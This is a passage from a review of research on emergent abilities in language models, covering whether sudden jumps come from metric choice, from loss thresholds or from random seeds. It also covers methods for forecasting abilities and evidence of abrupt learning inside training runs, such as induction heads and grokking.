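Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, because the answer may be a single letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the general case as a smooth score with a pass mark. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit if it gives the right one a probability of 49%, and full credit at 51%. But a test with thousands of questions averages over many such steps, so the total score should jump only if models reach the pass mark on many questions at about the same model size.

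Wei and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They noted that exact match can hide gradual improvement, and on six emergent tasks they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they called the explanation incomplete, because emergence also appeared on classification tasks and because they could not predict from the loss where scores would rise.

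### Rescored sums and invented jumps

To test their argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only exact matches as correct, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

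However, only four models were available for the study, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Because of that gap, the results cannot show whether the curve changes gradually or abruptly between those two models.

Small test sets also contribute to the impression of a jump. A model with p = 0.25 would get about one five-token answer in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions it would score zero about nine times in ten, and a researcher could easily conclude that it lacked the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance on both tasks when graded by exact match.

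"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics appeared in a hand-made list of emergent abilities. Two of those four, exact match and a multiple-choice mark that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This fits well with the paper's argument that apparent emergence can come from the choice of metric, though the concentration would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics.

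For some LaMDA results, the researchers could also change the metric. When they replaced the multiple-choice mark with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported emergent abilities. One set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

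These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the reported jumps. The published paper says that large language models may still have emergent abilities. The preprint was worded less carefully in places, stating that the researcher's metric creates emergent abilities where the final version says the metric can explain them. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

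### What partial credit leaves out

Partial credit helps show progress, but it can hide a threshold that matters to the user. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci give the example of a model that answers 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724. Only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Someone using the model for bookkeeping needs the whole number to be right, and someone running a program that fails if one line is wrong needs every line to be right. For these users, the rise from 17% to 77% in the worked example is real, and a model at the lower figure is nearly useless.

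For dangerous abilities too, exact match could be a better measure than partial credit, because a plan for a cyberattack with one wrong step may do no harm. Partial credit would still be useful as a warning that smaller models were getting closer. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric depends on what people care about, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

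Berti and colleagues also object to how the GPT-3 results were presented. With more test data, the exact-match curves looked smooth on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. On that axis, a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more space than one from 0.1% to 1%. Berti and colleagues reasonably ask whether the rise to nearly 100% should still count as a jump.

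Their other objection is that some jumps remain when the metric gives partial credit. Their examples, partly from Wei and colleagues, include naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The translation example is weaker than it seems, because its metric, BLEU, can change abruptly even though it gives partial credit for matching sequences of words. Schaeffer and colleagues show this in an appendix, and also show that BLEU gives even a perfect three-word translation a score of zero.

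### Abilities below a certain loss

A better test is to find a task on which performance stays at chance and apply several metrics to it. Du, Zeng and colleagues did this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's pre-training loss with its scores on 12 tests.

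Models with the same loss had similar scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. A small model trained on more text can therefore match a larger one trained on less. This helps explain why abilities appear at such different sizes in different model families.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues summarise the pattern as:

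score above chance = f(loss) if loss is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here the function f increases as loss falls. Since loss depends on size, a threshold in loss also implies one in size. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7, and the loss above 1.7 is proportional to size^(−0.1). If a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.3, a model would need about 6 billion parameters to reach 2.2, so a small fall in loss can require a much larger model.

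Changing the metric did not remove the threshold on the two exam tests. The average probability that models gave to the right option stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. A small test set cannot explain the threshold either, at least for MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions. If a model were guessing, its score would typically differ from 25% by only about 0.4 percentage points.

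The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because the score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5, while one that always gives all four options 25% scores 0.75, even though neither model's answer depends on the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of ability, and by that standard the threshold was still there.

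Du and colleagues suggest that the same problem affects the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curve would mostly reflect smaller models becoming less overconfident in wrong answers.

Du and colleagues make a related criticism of a study by Xia and colleagues, which found that the probability models gave to correct answers rose smoothly. They point out that the probability of incorrect answers was also rising, and that the two began to diverge only late in training. A model that is learning what exam answers generally look like will improve on this metric before it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

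This is the strongest evidence here against the metric explanation, but it supports a bend in the curve better than a jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues also used the alternative metrics only on the two exam tests. They scored the mathematics problems by exact match, so the metric explanation could still apply to those.

The figure of 2.2 also has no special meaning outside this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Loss does not always predict ability, either. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found that two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on tasks associated with emergence.

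### One training run or many

Most scaling curves have only one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues trained between 200 and 250 small models at each size on artificial tasks such as counting, varying only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability usually appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that had largely learned the task and one that had largely failed, so training a single model could have given either result.

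The share of successful models grew smoothly with size. Suppose 20% of small models succeed, 50% of medium ones and 80% of large ones. Someone who trains one model of each size could easily see two failures followed by a success and report a sudden jump, but training a hundred of each would show a gradual rise in the number of successes.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric. They found the same pattern in language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters after resetting part of each model and training it further on exam questions. If they are right, the jump in a single series of models can be real, and its timing depends partly on chance. A company training one very large model would then be unable to predict which group the model would fall into, even with a good estimate of the odds. However, nobody has shown that training a frontier model from scratch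 involves this much chance.

Sun and Wang (2025) analysed results for thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But they combined results from models that differed in architecture and training, so the overall curve could look gradual even if each model family acquired an ability abruptly at a different size.

Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled the data much more tightly. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. When biographies made up less than a certain proportion of the data, models learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Learning also increased sharply at a certain model size, and both transitions remained when the researchers measured loss. This is good evidence that a sharp change does not require a strict metric, though memorising invented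 facts is very different from most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

### Sharp, unpredictable and new

Opinion remains divided. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that nonlinear metrics largely explain the apparent jumps, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents their suddenness as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside models, says the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal states. This seems the best reading of the evidence. Quanta Magazine had also reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

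Some of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that performance rises sharply with scale, that the rise is unpredictable, and that something new has formed inside the model. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Whether a performance curve looks sharp depends on the metric, the axis and the spacing between models. Long answers scored by exact match often produce a sharp curve, while the same answers scored by token edit distance often produce a smooth one. Both curves can accurately describe the same models, so the choice of metric should depend on the purpose. A user deciding whether to rely on a model's arithmetic needs exact match, but a researcher watching for early signs of an ability needs a more sensitive metric.

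Researchers can still predict a sharp curve if they know how p grows with size, because they can calculate in advance where p^L will rise sharply. A curve that bends gently may be hard to predict, as with Du and colleagues' exam results, because the flat part doesn't show where the bend will come. The smooth curves in the Stanford paper do not settle whether abilities are predictable, because the researchers drew them after the larger models existed, and forecasting an ability beforehand is a harder test.

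This claim is also the most important for safety. Developers can prepare for a steep rise if they know roughly when to expect it, but even a slow rise may surprise them if no earlier test detected the ability. Ganguli and colleagues' worry is therefore still partly justified. Better metrics and larger test sets would have given earlier warning about arithmetic, but they may not do so for every dangerous ability.

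The claim that something new has formed inside the model needs a different kind of evidence. In the image experiments, a cut-off produced a sharp curve although the networks' error was falling smoothly. A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that models learn many separate small skills from text. If so, the average loss could fall smoothly even if a model acquired each skill suddenly. The model would be unable to do a task that needed five of those skills until it had learned all five.

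Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, say that a benchmark curve alone can never establish emergence in the sense used in physics and biology. Researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour without referring to every weight. They could then change that mechanism and see whether the ability changed with it. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way.

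## Predicting an ability before it appears

If abilities grow gradually with scale, developers should be able to forecast what a large model will do by testing smaller ones. The significance of a successful forecast depends on how much less compute the smaller models used and whether they already had a little of the ability.

### GPT-4

The best-known forecasts come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

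OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using a set of exercises called HumanEval. The pass rate is how often a model's program does what the exercise asks. This time the smaller models had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is compute, and α and k are fitted numbers. Suppose k is 0.1 and a small model typically passes 10% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of that pass rate is about 2.3. Using a thousand times more compute halves this to about 1.15, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 32%.

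OpenAI left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished, which few later researchers have done. But it did not disclose the numerical error or the model's size or compute, so outsiders cannot check the result. The formula works only on exercises that the smaller models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore forecast the growth of an ability that small models already had, rather than the appearance of a new one.

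Extrapolating a trend can give the wrong forecast, as a task called Hindsight Neglect shows. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The question then describes a bet where the odds and the outcome disagree, such as someone who takes a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet was a mistake, but a model that has learned to judge by outcomes will answer that it was worth taking. Scores on this task had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed it.

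### Counting rare successes

A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually score zero in 100 tries. In 10,000 tries, it will succeed about 10 times, and a model that succeeds 0.2% of the time will succeed about 20 times. With enough tries, a researcher can therefore see progress between two models that would usually both score zero in 100.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a method called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a problem until it has been right once or twice, or has tried about 100,000 times. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of tries.

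The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted a curve much like OpenAI's to the results of the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then forecast how the largest would do. They made one forecast from the average score on each task and another by fitting each problem separately.

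| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from averages | Forecast by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python exercises, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Python exercises, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first result, a forecast that was off by only 0.05% of the true value. The forecast for naming films was off by 19%. Fitting problems separately helped on the other three tests, probably because easy and hard problems improve at different speeds. For problems the small models never solved, the researchers used the loss on the correct answer instead.

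These forecasts did not extrapolate very far. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. Hu and colleagues show more firmly that small models can improve steadily even while their success rates are so low that an ordinary test would record them as zero.

Some tasks did not follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that required the model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 tries. The researchers fitted curves to the results on these tasks afterwards but did not forecast them.

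Hu and colleagues prove that if a task needs several steps and each step follows the formula, progress on the task should slow down, because the steps that improve quickly drive it at first and the slowest one eventually limits it. This conflicts with the common explanation that abilities appear suddenly because a task needs several steps. They suggest instead that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that progress speeds up when the faster-improving one overtakes the other. A forecast from small models would then describe the slower-improving mechanism. Their curve for two mechanisms fits the results better, but they call their test of this idea superficial.

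### Fine-tuning as an early signal

PassUntil does not suit multiple-choice tests, because a model can often be right by guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found another signal that works there too. When they fine-tuned models on a task, performance began to rise above chance in weaker models than it did with prompting alone. More fine-tuning examples moved the rise to still weaker models. They describe this shift with the formula:

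loss at which the ability appears = k × (log D)^α + c

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and c are fitted constants. Suppose α is 1, and the ability appears at a pre-training loss of 2.10 with 8,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.00 with 1,000. For a model given only five examples in its prompt, the formula gives a loss of about 1.75. Developers can use a scaling law to estimate how large a model would need to be to reach that loss.

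The researchers fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training, nearly all of them at chance when prompted. They then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores really began to rise. By leaving out the later versions of the small model, they also measured how far ahead they could forecast:

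| Task | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the models used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

A margin of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues calculated that lowering the loss by about 0.15 would take a model with roughly 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. They were forecasting performance on difficult programming problems, of which the existing models solved at most 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise between 250 and 500 billion parameters, but they had no larger model to test this on.

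The method handles a harder case than OpenAI's coding forecast, because it starts from models that cannot yet do the task. But a fourfold lead in compute is too short to give warning if a company's next model uses ten times as much compute as its last. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect, and they think the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

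### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It chooses correctly if the three wrong answers get 20% each, but not if one of them gets 50%. To forecast the score, a researcher therefore has to know how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

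In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much this matters in five families of models. For each question in a set of science problems, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. When the score was the log probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the score compared the right answer's probability with those of the listed options, only 40% of the questions passed that threshold. The correlation was weaker still when the score counted only whether the model chose correctly.

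A larger test does not solve the problem, because these shifts do not average out. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is a serious rival to the right answer. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the relationship either. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found some regularity to build on, but the probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer. Coding tests avoid this difficulty, which may be one reason OpenAI's forecast went well.

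### When easy and hard questions cancel out

A flat average can also hide two opposite trends. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models and sorted more than 14,000 exam questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, while performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again.

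Suppose that, as models grow, the score on easy questions goes from 60% to 70% and back to 60%, while the score on hard ones goes from 20% to 10% and back to 20%. The average stays at 40%. When both scores then start to rise, the average climbs sharply after a long period in which nothing seemed to change.

Wu and Lo think hard questions often contain a trap that slightly better models fall into. One question asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow". The smaller models assigned an average probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. Learning some physics can make a model worse at this question until it also learns to notice the word "doesn't". But Wu and Lo graded difficulty by how the smaller models had done, so the hardest group was bound to contain questions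 that misled those models.

Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the rise in scores. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, extended both and took the average. On three tests, this average matched the later rise better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. But they chose the form of their curves after observing how the two groups behaved, and their data extended to the point where scores began to rise. A developer whose largest model was well short of that point would have much less evidence on which to base a forecast.

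### Simple laws and their exceptions

Researchers disagree about how often a simple formula can predict test scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes such forecasts as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss, citing Lourie and colleagues (2025) among others. It adds that models with similar training compute can perform very differently after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

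*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on 12 popular benchmarks when the ratio of training text to model size was fixed. Both findings can be true, because controlling the whole training process removes much of the variation found among public models. Controlled experiments also provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of test. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), earlier approaches had not been tried on difficult reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

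Another option is to let a neural network learn the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its mean absolute error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. However, the network extrapolates from past scores, which contain little information while a model is still scoring at chance. Berti and colleagues describe a different approach by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who used simpler tasks as early indicators and found emergent abilities harder to forecast than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

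### Giving small models hints

The best results for models that score near zero come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They made each problem easier by an adjustable amount, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models that failed without help then began to succeed, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew. Leaving aside the limits at the top and bottom of the curve, the formula is:

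accuracy = sigmoid( a × log₁₀ C + b × H + c )

C is training compute and H is the amount of help, from 0 for none to 1 for the whole solution. If a is 2 and b is 8, seeing half the solution adds 4 to the sum, as much as a hundred times more compute would. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to forecast how well a large model will do without help.

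The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems using Delphi, a series of models trained the same way with different amounts of compute. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until they reached about 10²² operations of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, every model above about 10¹⁹ operations scored more than 7%. In the best version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word the small model wrote, which allowed H to go above 1. Using only models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the researchers forecast the largest model's accuracy, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast that was 13 points too low.

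Across five model families and three sets of problems, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them. The standard curve sometimes failed badly. Based on the two smallest models in one family, it predicted a score of nearly 100% on a mathematics competition where the largest model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

This greatly improves on a fourfold lead, but the larger models already existed, so the forecasts were not made in advance. The Delphi result also depended on averaging several training runs at most sizes. Without averaging, the mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Most importantly, hints require a correct solution to every problem. Developers could write solutions for a known danger, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, but not for an ability that nobody had thought to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried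 their method on safety tests.

### Forecasts after reinforcement learning

Current models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which can change their scores without any change in pre-training. Some researchers forecast the later part of a run from its beginning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes fitting curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of 16,000-GPU-hour runs on mathematics problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports curves fitted to the first 200 steps and tested up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Scores in mathematics followed the forecast, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. A curve that assumed steady gains with each doubling of compute increasingly overestimated the results, while one that levelled off did better.

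These forecasts cover only a doubling of compute within one run. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether pre-training could predict the outcome of reinforcement learning. They trained small models on human chess games, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after the largest amount. A model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics. These results help in choosing between models, but a rank correlation does not measure how many points a forecast would miss by.

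The chess experiments also show that a test before reinforcement learning can miss a hidden ability. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already rated as likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's three most likely moves, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move instead. A developer who checked only each model's most likely move before training would have seen no sign of the ability, though repeated sampling might have revealed it.

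## Abrupt learning inside a training run

Forecasts usually compare finished models, but an ability can also appear suddenly while a single model trains. Researchers look for this by saving copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, and testing each one. Checkpoints provide the best evidence that some abilities arrive suddenly, and they let researchers look for what changed inside the model when an ability appeared.

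### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token. These weights, which together form the head's attention pattern, determine how much information the head takes from each earlier token.

An induction head continues repeated text. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier in a document and "atten" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "tion" and makes "tion" a likely next token. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token.

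Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form within a short window of training, just as models get much better at using context. The window did not coincide with a scheduled change in training settings such as the learning rate, and small models trained on other text went through the same change. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting what followed a repeated word when it differed from what had followed the first time, as one would expect if they had begun to copy.

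*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports experiments on an artificial task in which one mechanism replaced another during training. Early on, heads in the first layer contributed directly to the answers. Then the loss suddenly fell to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. After this change, cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

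The timing of a sudden change can still be predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a minimal version of the problem and finds that the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait.

### Grokking

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps, it answered almost all the training problems correctly. It improved very little on the others until about step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to master them. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

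The delay in that example is extreme because the researchers had switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually helps networks generalise. The delay also depends on the amount of data. On another task, with 25–30% of the problems in the training set, removing one percentage point of data increased the typical training time by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the share from 30% to 25% would make training take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and test problems rises more or less together.

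A model can change internally while its test score stays flat. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm that one of them had learned. The model placed each number on a circle, added two numbers by combining their rotations, and used the resulting angle to find the answer. It did this at five frequencies at once, and the signals reinforced one another only at the right answer.

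The researchers could then measure how much of this algorithm existed at each point in training. They calculated the network's error when they kept only the five frequencies, and again when they removed only those. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training problems. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually switched to the general method. Its error on the test problems stayed flat during this period, but its error with only the five frequencies began to fall, and removing those frequencies raised its error on the training problems more and more. Its test error dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

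Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only from the finished algorithm, and they could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive such measures after training and apply them to earlier checkpoints, but a developer who wants a warning would need them beforehand.

Grokking also requires many passes through the same data, whereas pre-training usually involves few. But *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports hidden progress in single-pass training. The models it studied at first performed poorly on both training and test problems, gradually built useful internal features, then suddenly mastered the task.

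### Ten seeds at each size

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed evidence for models trained on ordinary text. The paper uses Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random starting weights.

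The tasks were simple. In one, the model had to finish repeating a string it had just seen. In another, it had to continue a numbered list. In a third, it was given text that mentioned John and Mary and then described John giving something away, and it had to name Mary as the recipient.

The researchers tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct next token. It stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at different times for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Because probability is continuous, a strict pass mark cannot have created these jumps.

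### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one just before it to find out what had changed. They ran both checkpoints on the same text, replaced one attention head's pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the pattern from the later one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for each head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together. This recovered most of the ability without changing the earlier checkpoint's weights.

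The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the relevant information, but its heads were not yet attending to the right tokens. To repeat a string, the model needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied. On the John and Mary task, one head at first placed much of its attention weight on John and later shifted most of it to Mary.

The researchers selected heads by their effect on the answer, then ran the final test on the same text, which favours a good result. But the choice was not arbitrary, because when they repeated the selection with other strings in the largest models, the sets of heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would. The overlap varied a lot between seeds and was only about 1.4 times the chance level in one.

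Artificial tasks allowed a stricter test, because the researchers knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one, the model had to work out each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, it began to improve after about 100 steps. The rule was no harder than with short rows, so the hard part was finding the right cells among so many. Models with more attention heads generally did better, perhaps because each head searches separately. This may be why larger language models acquire abilities sooner.

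These models are tiny by current standards, and repeating a string is much simpler than writing software. The change may also have been less sudden than it looks, because checkpoints were 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart for most of training. Each measurement used a single example, and other examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually.

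### The odds of success

Chance also affects whether a model learns a task at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They found the split already described, in which some models succeeded and others of the same size failed.

Suppose 2 of 10 seeds succeed at a small size, 5 at a medium size and 9 at a large one. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average rises smoothly from 0.2 through 0.5 to 0.9, although no single model scores 0.5. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 72% chance of seeing one clean jump from failure to success, and a 15% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

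Models still need a minimum size to learn some tasks. On a counting task, no single-layer model, however wide, could handle longer sequences than it had trained on. In the addition experiments, successful models appeared abruptly at three layers but became the majority only at larger sizes. A jump in a single series of models is therefore a poor guide to the smallest model that can learn a task. Larger models are also not always more likely to succeed. Over some range of widths, wider models succeeded less often at counting, even though the successful ones kept improving.

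In one experiment, as in CoinRun, the training examples fitted two rules equally well. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, and the examples could be explained by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Only moving the main one turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a correct question, and most of the other training sentences favoured that rule. On test sentences that distinguished the two rules, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Models with the same training data can therefore generalise in opposite ways, depending only on chance.

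Zhao and colleagues partly reset larger language models and trained them further. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, the 80 versions of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored either near 0% or at least 25% on such questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently. Partly resetting models provides weaker evidence than pre-training from scratch would. But the loss on exam questions also split into separate groups, while ordinary training loss varied smoothly across seeds.

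Baherwani and colleagues argue that larger models succeed more often because they learn attention patterns sooner. Suppose a training run lasts 143,000 steps, as Pythia's does, and the necessary pattern has the same small chance of forming at each step. If the pattern takes 500,000 steps to form on average, 25% of models will form it before training ends. The share rises to 76% if the average is 100,000 steps and 94% if it is 50,000. The chance of success therefore rises smoothly as the average wait gets shorter, even though each model changes suddenly, and some of the models that fail would have succeeded with more training.

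### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, put into mathematical form the hypothesis that a smooth pre-training loss averages over many separate skills, or quanta, each learned suddenly. They suppose that a model learns the most useful skills first, and that their usefulness follows a power law:

share of predictions that skill k helps with ∝ k^(−(α+1))

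If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions it helps with, a model that has learned the first n skills has approximately:

loss = floor + constant × n^(−α)

This has the same form as a scaling law. If every skill also needs the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size.

With α = 1, for example, the first skill removes about 61% of the loss above the floor, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%. The hundredth skill might greatly improve the model's performance on the few tokens that need it, but its effect on the average loss would be too small to notice.

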